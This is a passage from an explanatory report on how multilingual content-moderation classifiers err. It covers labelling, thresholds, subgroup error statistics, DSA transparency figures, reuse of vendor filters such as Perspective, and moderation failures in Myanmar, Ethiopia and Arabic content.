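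Training on real local posts can make much more difference. In the Nigerian study, the best model trained on Nigerian posts did far better on random Nigerian tweets than one trained on American posts. This is compatible with the Hindi results, because those came from translated requests to an AI assistant, while the Nigerian results came from hate speech that people had posted. A deployer could start with a broad model such as CREST and spend its labelling budget on the local writing and subjects where that model fails.

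### Choosing which messages to label

The easiest local labels to get are reviewers' past decisions, but these often cover only messages that the classifier flagged. If the threshold was 0.5, a team can use these labels to estimate precision at a threshold of 0.7, but not the miss rate or how much more abuse a threshold of 0.3 would catch.

Retraining on these labels can make the problem worse. The classifier learns from its wrongful flags, so it may stop flagging some harmless messages. It learns nothing from the abuse it missed, because no reviewer saw those messages. If the deployer also counts every unflagged message as harmless, the missed abuse is mislabeled in the training data, and the new classifier learns to leave similar abuse unflagged.

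A fully random sample avoids this but contains very few harmful messages. One compromise is to label, say, one in ten messages with high scores and one in 1,000 with low scores. Each labelled message then counts as ten or 1,000 messages in the calculations. Reviewers find more harmful messages for the same effort, but the estimated miss rate can vary widely from sample to sample, because each harmful message found among the low scores adds 1,000 to the estimated number of misses.

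Reviewers who label text also need to understand it. Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritizes sending them to moderators who are likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors but gives no measured results. If the system works, it should also improve the labels Meta has for testing and retraining its Arabic classifiers.

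### Meta's thresholds after October 7, 2023

A threshold is quick to change, so a platform may change it in an emergency without first checking the effect on error rates. Meta lowered its thresholds after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Managers tightened Instagram's automatic filters as hateful comments surged in the region, and later tightened them again only for the Palestinian territories, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell in *The Wall Street Journal*.

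Other outlets repeated the *Journal*'s figures. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) reports that Meta normally hid a comment if its system was 80% certain that it was hostile, but lowered this threshold to 40% for parts of the Middle East. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the threshold for Palestinians then fell to 25%. Meta said Palestinian users posted more comments that broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere.

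Meta later confirmed that it had toughened moderation of Palestinian comments. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* drew on leaked documents in which an engineer worried that the change might introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta told the BBC that the measure was a necessary response to a spike in hateful content from the Palestinian territories. It said it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

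A lower threshold can be a legitimate correction when hostile comments become more common. But the cut from 80% to 25% was very large. If the scores were well calibrated beforehand and only prevalence changed, the odds that a comment was hostile would have to rise twelvefold before a score of 25% meant an 80% chance of being hostile. A lower threshold would also make sense if the classifier scored hostile comments in Palestinian Arabic too low. Meta could have tested both explanations by labelling a random sample of comments, but none of these reports gives error rates at either threshold.

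Meta's stated aim of getting the same results in each region also disadvantages some people who post harmless comments. Suppose that 2% of comments are hostile in one region and 6% in another, and a platform wants unflagged hostile comments to make up no more than 1% of all comments in either. The platform can miss half of the hostile comments in the first region but only a sixth in the second. With the same classifier, a lower miss rate usually means a higher false-positive rate, so people in the second region are more likely to have harmless comments hidden because others there post more hostile ones.

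The classifiers' weakness in the local languages made the change riskier. The *Journal* reported that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta struggles with content moderation specifically in Hebrew* reported that internal documents showed Meta had no precision measure for its Hebrew enforcement. Meta said it had several other ways to measure accuracy. Without comparable figures for the two languages, Meta could not easily tell whether its thresholds treated Arabic and Hebrew speakers alike.

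Separately from hiding comments, Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, this change covered content from both Israel and Gaza in all languages, under Meta's policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The board accepts that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it noted in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that the lower thresholds made wrongful removals more likely and that Meta had not restored the original thresholds by December 11, 2023.

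That case concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's system removed it from Instagram, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had high confidence that the video broke the rules. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the board took up the case. With confidence that high, the system might have removed the video even at the old threshold. No person reviewed the appeal when it was rejected, so Meta got no independent label from it that could have revealed the error.

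## Measuring and reporting performance by subgroup

A platform that tests its classifier in ten languages will nearly always measure a gap between the best-served and worst-served languages, even if the classifier works equally well in all ten. Suppose the true error rate is 10% everywhere and reviewers check 100 cases per language. Each measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements are about 3.1 standard errors apart on average, so the expected gap is about 9 points. The table gives the expected gap, in percentage points, from simulations by Sabadin and colleagues in which every group had a true error rate of 10%.

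| Groups compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Halving the gap that chance creates between the highest and lowest group scores takes four times as many test cases per group. This gap also grows with the number of groups, so a vendor that tests 20 languages will tend to look less fair than one that tests five, even if their classifiers are equally good.

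### Telling a real gap from noise

Analysts usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around such a figure. They draw cases at random from the test data, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculate the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method fails badly for the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups. In simulations with ten groups, Sabadin and colleagues found that the interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

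One reason is that the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the results pile up above zero. The other is that the bootstrap starts from rates that already contain chance differences and then adds more. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, work this out for the variance between groups, a measure of how far all the groups' rates are spread out:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

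In the ten-language example, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.03² = 0.0009. A bootstrap sample treats the measured rates as the truth and draws from them again, which roughly doubles the noise to 0.0018. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise from both steps from each bootstrap result. They tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all groups truly had the same performance, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance, and the corrected ones contained it more than 99% of the time. When performance differed between groups, the ordinary intervals contained it 10% to 15% of the time, and the corrected ones 93% to 95%.

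The correction can change whether a model appears to perform differently across groups. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, and compared the share of high earners it identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between groups, but the corrected ones included zero, partly because some groups were tiny. The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the test data.

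A permutation test is simpler to explain to a buyer or regulator. The analyst shuffles which cases belong to which group, keeping each group the same size, then calculates the gap between the best and worst groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap to expect if group made no difference. If many test cases share a template or author, the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together, so the analyst shuffles whole templates or authors instead of individual cases.

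Sabadin and colleagues applied this to their eleven-language test. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance. For PolyGuard, the gap in wrongful flags was 12.3 points, slightly less than the 12.6 expected by chance. This weakens their conclusion that PolyGuard both flags the most harmless text and misses a lot of hate in Arabic. The finding about missed hate still stands, but the extra wrongful flags could easily be due to chance.

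If a classifier's error rate is 20% for one group and 10% for the others, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the one group's rate is 15%, the test needs about 800. These counts apply separately to harmless messages, which are used to measure the false-positive rate, and harmful messages, which are used to measure the miss rate. Where 0.7% of messages are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 random messages in each language to find 200 harmful ones, or 114,000 to find 800. A smaller test can miss a serious problem. If a classifier catches all 20 harmful messages in a group's sample, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 16%.

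Reporting false positives without false negatives saves money but can hide poor performance. A classifier that works poorly in a language may flag very little of it, as the guard models did with romanised Hindi. A regulator who penalised only wrongful flags would therefore reward vendors for leaving Hindi speakers unprotected.

### What medicine asks for

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, includes reporting performance estimates with confidence intervals for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. STANDING Together, a set of international recommendations from the same year, is mainly about data. Under these recommendations, health dataset creators should document who is included and who is missing, and developers should check their models' performance in groups at risk of worse results. Neither document sets a minimum number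 of cases per group or a maximum acceptable performance gap between groups.

US rules have been less settled. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending subgroup results for AI-enabled medical devices, but guidance does not bind manufacturers, and many hospital prediction tools never go through FDA review. Also from January 2025, a health department rule required sellers of certified record software to give hospitals information about the validity and fairness of the predictive models they supply. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping this requirement. A separate civil rights rule, which applied from May 2025, required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not require a table of results by subgroup.

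Hospitals may not see these numbers even when published standards call for them. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues) compared 15 earlier guidelines with the documents that Epic gave its customers for 12 widely used models in March 2021. The guidelines contained 220 different items, and the median document covered 39% of those that applied to it (range 31% to 47%).

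| Item | Guidelines that include it (of 15) | Epic documents that reported it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 11 | 12 |
| Confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty | 10 | 0 |
| External validation | 9 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 9 | 5 |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients not flagged) | 8 | 1 |
| Performance by subgroup | 8 | 4 |
| Calibration plot | 6 | 0 |

The 39% figure makes the documents look worse than they are, because 77 of the 220 items appear in only one guideline and some performance measures nearly duplicate others. The missing items in the table are more worrying. Every document gave the AUROC, but most left out the error rates that show how many patients the model misses and how many false alarms staff get. The four documents with subgroup results gave no confidence intervals, so a hospital could not tell whether a difference between subgroups was real or due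 to chance.

These findings come from a single vendor, Epic, which has since revised its documents. After Lu and colleagues discussed an early version of the paper with Epic's data scientists, the company added confidence intervals and more detail on missing data.

### Model cards and research on hate speech

The closest equivalent for safety classifiers is the model card, a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in their 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. One of their two example cards compared two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier on sentences that were identical except for the group they named, and gave separate results for terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". Model cards covered nine of the ten fairness items that Lu and colleagues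 found across all 15 guidelines, more than any other guideline.

Many developers now publish model cards, but often without the subgroup results that the cards were originally meant to report. A list of languages doesn't replace those results. Sabadin and colleagues note that the card for the open toxicity classifier they tested lists fourteen training languages, but a deployer would have to run its own test to learn how far the scores shift in any other language. Such a list can also give false confidence, since PolyGuard did worst in two languages it officially covers.

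Some guard-model developers, such as ServiceNow, publish results by language, usually as F1 scores. But F1 combines misses and wrongful flags, so two languages can have the same score even if the classifier's errors are mostly misses in one and mostly wrongful flags in the other. The system cards that AI companies publish with new models mainly describe how the assistant responds to harmful requests. Readers can learn little from these results about a separate filter in front of the assistant, which can block a harmless question before it reaches the assistant.

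Academic work on hate speech has similar gaps. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. The review counts whether researchers reported such an analysis, so a study that found large gaps between groups counts the same as one that found none.

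### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated moderation systems they use. Article 42 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to report these indicators separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, warned that this allowed poor reporting. Plain accuracy is unsuitable when harm is rare, and the act does not specify whose labels or which test data to use. A template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) solves part of the problem. Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of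 moderation system and describe how they calculated them. The template does not require a false-positive rate, and platforms need to describe differences between demographic groups only "where possible".

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, explains why figures like these matter more than counts of removals and appeals. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was probably removing more posts that broke no rules, but the number of such posts can't be determined from appeals. Davy adds that some groups appeal more readily than others, which makes appeals an especially poor way to compare groups. Davy also argues that the Digital Services Act requires hardly any measures of quality, a complaint that the template,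 as written, partly addresses.

Platforms published the first reports in the new format in February 2026 and a second round in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first round for eight large social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 languages, and X for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. It is unclear which LinkedIn did, because the paper describes it in one place as reporting by language and in another by country.

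Reporting accuracy by country is a poor substitute for reporting it by language, because a Belgian average mixes Dutch, French and German, and a German average includes people who post in Turkish or Arabic. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. Even full compliance would leave out Arabic because it is not an official EU language, although classifiers did badly on it in the eleven-language test.

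The table gives each platform's overall figures. The last column is a calculation from them. If *a* is accuracy, *v* precision and *r* recall, and all three describe the same set of cases, the share of those cases that broke the rules is:

*p* = (1 − *a*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *v*) / *v*]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
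| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | About 59% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its systems missed 48% of violations, because nearly everything on Facebook is harmless. A program that removed nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.92%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% seems too low to cover everything its systems catch, so the company may have counted only some kinds of automatic removal. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain the figure.

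The last column suggests that the platforms measured recall on different kinds of data, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking them. Facebook appears to have used something like ordinary traffic, where violations are rare and many go unnoticed. TikTok's figures fit a set in which 96% of the cases broke the rules, perhaps posts that its systems or users had already picked out. Little can be inferred from a recall of 93.8% on that set about abuse that nobody noticed. The figures also imply that TikTok's systems flagged about 22 of every 36 harmless cases in the set, although that estimate is very sensitive to rounding.

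Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of cases, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% require an accuracy of at least 89%, and the reported accuracy is lower than that. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries, and other platforms may have done the same, so the implied shares are only a rough guide. Comparisons over time have similar problems. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and, in the new format, 91.8% for the second half. The drop may reflect a different method rather than worse moderation.

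A figure for one language can be just as hard to interpret. The digital rights group EFF reports that, according to leaked documents, Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This could mean that the systems deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, in which case Arabic speakers could hardly have used the platform, or that 77% of the deleted posts were nonviolent. The second reading implies a precision of 23%, which is still bad but involves far fewer posts.

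Outsiders can't check the language figures against the EU's public database of moderation decisions either. *Trading nuance for scale?*, which analysed 439 million of those decisions, lists the lack of language-specific data among the database's limitations.

*Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish review of eight platforms' reports, concludes that platforms prioritize some EU languages over others.

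### A specimen table

A useful subgroup table would combine the intervals and calibration expected in medicine with the two error rates that matter in moderation. The figures below are invented for a platform in Kenya that has labelled random samples of messages in English, Swahili and a mixture of the two. Each sample contains 200 harmful messages. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | English | Swahili | Mixed |
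|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages labelled | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share harmful | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Average predicted chance of harm | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 of 19,800 | 1,188 of 19,800 | 294 of 9,800 |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% (4.7–5.3) | 6.0% (5.7–6.3) | 3.0% (2.7–3.4) |
| Harmful messages missed | 30 of 200 | 44 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Miss rate | 15% (11–21) | 22% (17–28) | 45% (38–52) |
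| Precision | 15% (13–17) | 12% (10–13) | 27% (23–32) |
| AUROC | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) |

The classifier misses 45% of the abuse in mixed-language messages, even though these messages have the lowest false-positive rate and the highest precision. A report limited to those two measures would make the classifier appear to serve people who mix languages best. The gap in miss rates is 30 points, while chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of about 5 points with three groups of this size.

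The other rows show that the classifier predicts 0.7% of mixed messages are harmful when 2.0% are, so its scores are too low. Lowering the threshold for mixed text would catch more abuse, but the lower AUROC suggests that this would not be enough. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave mixed text the same 5% false-positive rate as English would still miss about 36% of harmful messages. The platform probably also needs to train the classifier on mixed text.

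The table also needs a short note below it giving the model version, the threshold, the dates and how the platform drew the sample, with a link to the written policy. The note should also list who labelled the messages and how often the reviewers disagreed. Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the classifier with individual native speakers on the same cases, which shows whether a poor result comes from a weak classifier or ambiguous messages.

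### Cost, privacy and gaming

This small table required 50,000 labels, and finer breakdowns need more. Reporting both error rates for ten languages and five kinds of harm means filling 100 cells. At 200 cases per cell, that takes 20,000 cases, plus the extra harmless messages that reviewers must read to find the harmful ones. A large platform can label this many messages, but a small forum can't. The forum can instead label more of the high-scoring messages and weight the results, combine several months of data, or start with the two or three languages its users write most. It should still publish results for small groups, even with wide intervals, because leaving them out hides how the classifier performs for the people it is most likely to serve poorly.

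Privacy is a more serious objection when the groups are racial or religious, since a platform would need data about its users that it arguably should not collect. Language and script raise fewer difficulties because they are visible in the message. For dialect, a platform could use software to estimate which messages are in the dialect, but mistakes in the estimate distort the measured gap in error rates. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 20% for a dialect and 5% for everything else. If only 70% of the messages sorted into the dialect group belong there, and 5% of the messages sorted into the other group are also in the dialect, the measured rates would be about 15.5% and 5.8%, a gap of about 10 points instead of 15.

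That calculation assumes the sorting mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. If the software recognises only the most distinctive dialect messages, and the classifier flags those most often, the gap could look too large instead. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) provides methods for estimating how far such errors could shift the result. According to the paper, the distortion can be substantial when the estimated size of a group is far from its true size. A platform could also pay volunteers who identify with a group to contribute and label messages, which avoids guessing whether other users belong to it.

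A company can also choose an easy test, such as measuring recall on posts its systems have already caught or leaving out a language it handles badly. It can even narrow the gap between groups by making the classifier worse for the group it serves best, so the report should include the worst-served group's error rates as well as the gap. Requiring random samples and full counts would make the first two tactics harder, but readers would still have to trust the company's labels.

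Independent audits could help with that. The Digital Services Act requires them for the largest platforms, and Zornetta (2026) treats them as a way to deal with disclosures that outsiders cannot verify. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but submitted only 0.17 million matching records to the public database. Comparing totals can expose such a mismatch, but it cannot test a miss rate. To do that, an auditor would need to draw its own random sample of messages, including ones the system left alone, and have speakers of each language label them without seeing the platform's decisions.

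## Who bears the errors when a vendor's filter is reused

An audit of that kind suits a platform with millions of users. Most organisations that run safety classifiers are much smaller, such as a newspaper with a comment section or a shop with a chatbot, and they usually use a filter that someone else built. As a result, the people who notice an error or suffer from it often can't correct it.

| | Knows about error rates | Can change | Cost of a wrongful flag | Cost of a miss |
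|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Results on its own test data | The model and any default threshold | Little, unless customers leave | Little, unless customers leave |
| Deployer | Nothing local until it labels its own messages | The threshold and what happens to flagged messages | Reviewers' time, users who give up | Users who leave, complaints, sometimes lawsuits |
| Author of a harmless message | What happened to their own messages | Their wording | A lost message or account | None |
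| Target of abuse | The abuse they see | Nothing, though they can report it | None | The abuse itself |

Suppose a filter handles 10 million harmless messages a day. Of these, 8 million are in a language with a false-positive rate of 1% and 2 million are in a language with a rate of 4%. The filter wrongly flags 80,000 messages in each language, so a fifth of the messages account for half of the wrongful flags. The overall rate of 1.6% hides the much higher rate in the second language. If errors fell at random, someone who wrote 20 harmless messages a week would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful flag in the first language and a 56% chance in the second.

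If this traffic were divided equally among 1,000 deployers with the same mix of languages, each would wrongly flag 80 messages a day in each language. A deployer that counts complaints would probably get about as many from one language as from the other and conclude that it treats both alike. Reviewing all 160 wrongful flags at 30 seconds each would take 80 minutes a day. A deployer that skips this review saves money, but the people whose messages were wrongly flagged lose those messages.

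A deployer would need to label about 425 harmless messages in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 4%. If all 1,000 deployers did this, they would label 850,000 messages to learn what the vendor could have learned from 850. The vendor's 850 labels would be enough only if error rates are similar across deployers, which the earlier evidence on case mix gives reason to doubt.

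### Perspective's reuse and closure

Perspective is the best-documented example of a widely reused filter. Its users included *The New York Times*, Vox Media and OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for other publishers. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues note that it outperformed academic hate-speech models on real posts but still performed poorly. A small publisher could hardly have built anything as good, so using it was a reasonable choice.

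Deployers could set their own thresholds, but they knew little about how the scores were produced. Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most vendors publish about their products, but it did not document who had labelled the training data. Outsiders could show that German text got higher scores than comparable text in other languages, or that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, but they could not find out why. The published documentation also omitted that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse later in a long comment did not affect its score.

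Jigsaw also retrained Perspective's model without giving users version numbers or a log of changes. It announced updates in an online group, but warned that some might not appear there. Researchers use *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of sentence openings, to test whether a language model continues them with toxic text. When researchers rescored the openings with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

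The later scores may well have been more accurate. But a publisher that kept the same threshold after such an update could have started letting through far more comments, without knowing whether they were harmless comments it had been blocking or abuse it had been catching. Research results changed too. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that the toxicity figures for one technique had changed dramatically within months of its publication, and found no announcement explaining the change.

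Perspective will stop providing scores after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It offers no direct help with migration, though it notes that Perspective inspired other tools. A publisher that switches to another model cannot just keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 from the new model comes with different error rates. The safest approach is to run both filters on the same comments while Perspective still works, and have people label a random sample plus extra comments on which the filters disagree.

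None of the obvious replacements solves every problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages and was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the model's name, much as Jigsaw did. A deployer can avoid silent updates and closure by keeping a fixed copy of an open guard model such as Llama Guard, but would have to retrain or replace it to keep up with new slang.

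Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 research datasets, so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with the old service. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its commercial competitors. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published its own tests for bias, and little comparable evidence exists for closed products.

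### Why shared filters make the same people fail repeatedly

Reusing a vendor's filter can concentrate errors on fewer people without changing the total. Suppose 1,000 people each try to join five websites, and each site wrongly blocks 10% of them.

| | Five filters with independent errors | One shared filter and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks in total | 500 | 500 |
| People blocked by at least one site | 410 | 100 |
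| People blocked by all five sites | 0.01 | 100 |

If the sites use independent filters, many people are rejected by one or two sites but can join others. A shared filter rejects the same 100 people at every site and accepts the rest. Each site's false-positive rate is 10% in both cases, so its operators could not discover the difference by testing their own system.

Real filters fall between these two extremes. Sites that share a model may choose different thresholds, but a site with a lower threshold still blocks everyone blocked by a site with a higher one. Filters from different vendors can also fail on the same people, because some messages are hard for any classifier and vendors often train on the same data. All three guard models in the eleven-language test were barely better than guessing on romanised Hindi, so switching between them would not have helped much.

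Two studies have measured this effect in other kinds of software. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues, compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the errors were independent. Sharing training data reliably made such failures more common, while sharing a pretrained model had mixed results. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, examined commercial services for text, images and speech. It found some inputs that every service got wrong, and when one service improved, it rarely improved on the inputs that all the others got wrong.

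Neither study followed real users from one moderated site to another, so nobody knows how many people are flagged wherever they write. The mechanism is simple enough that some people must be, particularly those who write in a dialect or language that the common training data misrepresents.

Misses are also correlated across sites. Someone who finds a spelling of a slur that gets past a shared filter can use it on every site that uses the filter. If the vendor fixes the error, all the sites benefit at once, so reuse is most harmful when the vendor never learns about it. A newspaper that restores an author's comment on appeal may never tell the vendor, and the filter may then flag the same words at the next newspaper.

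### Filters that shape and grade language models

A filter's errors can also affect people who never use a site that runs it. Developers of language models often score their training text with a toxicity classifier and remove whatever it flags. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective for this. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training text, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 83 tested it against other classifiers, and 18 were critiques.

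The best-known measurement of what such filtering removes is for a cruder method, a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the list that Google had used to clean a large collection of web pages. The list removed 42% of the documents that software identified as African American English and 6.2% of those it identified as white-aligned English. If the dialect was rare before filtering, its share of the collection would have fallen by more than a third. The list also disproportionately removed documents that mentioned gay and lesbian people, many of which were not offensive.

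In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of filtering with Perspective. They found that their interventions lowered automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. Albert Xu and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about several other ways of making models less toxic. A model trained on filtered text may therefore understand speakers of a dialect less well even if no guard model blocks them. More recent models learn from far more text, and these studies do not show how large the effect is today.

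Evaluating a model with the same classifier that labelled its training data hides the errors the model inherited. Suppose a toxicity service wrongly labels 20% of harmless messages in a dialect as toxic, and a developer trains a new classifier on its labels. If the developer also tests the new classifier against the service's labels, it will score 100% on those messages by reproducing every mistake, but only 80% by correctly labelling them all as harmless. Hartmann and colleagues found this circular evaluation in several influential datasets and benchmarks.

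The DeepMind study shows why human labels are needed to check Perspective's scores. After the researchers had strongly reduced toxicity as Perspective measured it, human raters often disagreed that the text it still scored as highly toxic was toxic.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Some large platforms build their own classifiers, so the vendor and the deployer are the same company. Meta, for example, can retrain its models, choose the thresholds and measure the errors. Its users still bear most of the consequences of those errors, and the best-known cases of missed harm come from countries whose languages Meta served poorly.

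In 2018 Facebook published an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. As Sabadin and colleagues summarise it, Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it could and should do more. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, reports that internal documents later leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen show that the company failed to stop the spread of hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

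Similar problems arose in northern Ethiopia, where government forces and their allies fought Tigrayan forces from November 2020 to November 2022. Amnesty International (2023) describes coded words used on Facebook. "Junta" at first referred to Tigrayan forces and then to Tigrayans in general, and other posts called them "weeds", "cancer" or "daytime hyenas". A translated list of English slurs would contain none of these terms, and a classifier that learned to flag "junta" would also block ordinary news about the war. Meta first translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages, in 2020, after posts calling for revenge accompanied violence that killed at least 177 people.

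Meta knew that its measures were inadequate, according to company documents that Amnesty International (2023) reviewed. One from 2020 includes the warning that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" in Ethiopia. In November 2021, attackers killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, after hostile posts about him on Facebook. His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya together with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation.

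A Kenyan court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the killing. The plaintiffs want Meta to create a fund for victims of hate and violence and to change its recommendation system, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). Meta has said that it invested heavily in moderation and removed hateful content. Amnesty International (2025) reports that after the ruling, Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal and kept seeking dismissal.

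These cases are good evidence that Meta protected some communities badly, but they don't establish a classifier's miss rate. Amnesty did not try to determine which individual posts broke international law. Some failures had nothing to do with detection, because users reported posts and Meta responded slowly or refused to remove them. The plaintiffs' main complaint is that Facebook's recommendations spread hateful posts. A better classifier would have reduced that spread but not necessarily prevented it.

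### Wrongly removed Arabic posts

Sources disagree about who made the mistakes behind the leaked figure of 77% for wrongly treated Arabic posts. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) attributes them to Meta's algorithms. The Associated Press reports that human moderators made them, flagging inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. If the Associated Press is right, the figure does not measure a classifier's error rate.

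Another leaked document showed that Facebook was wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was wrong, so the error rate for all Arabic removals was probably lower. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had hired more staff with knowledge of local dialects and topics, and admitted that it had more work to do on Arabic.

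A later review by BSR, also commissioned by Meta, examined the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. This made Arabic speakers more likely to have posts removed, and left people targeted by hostile Hebrew posts with less protection. Meta's legal obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations probably also raised the detection rate in Arabic.

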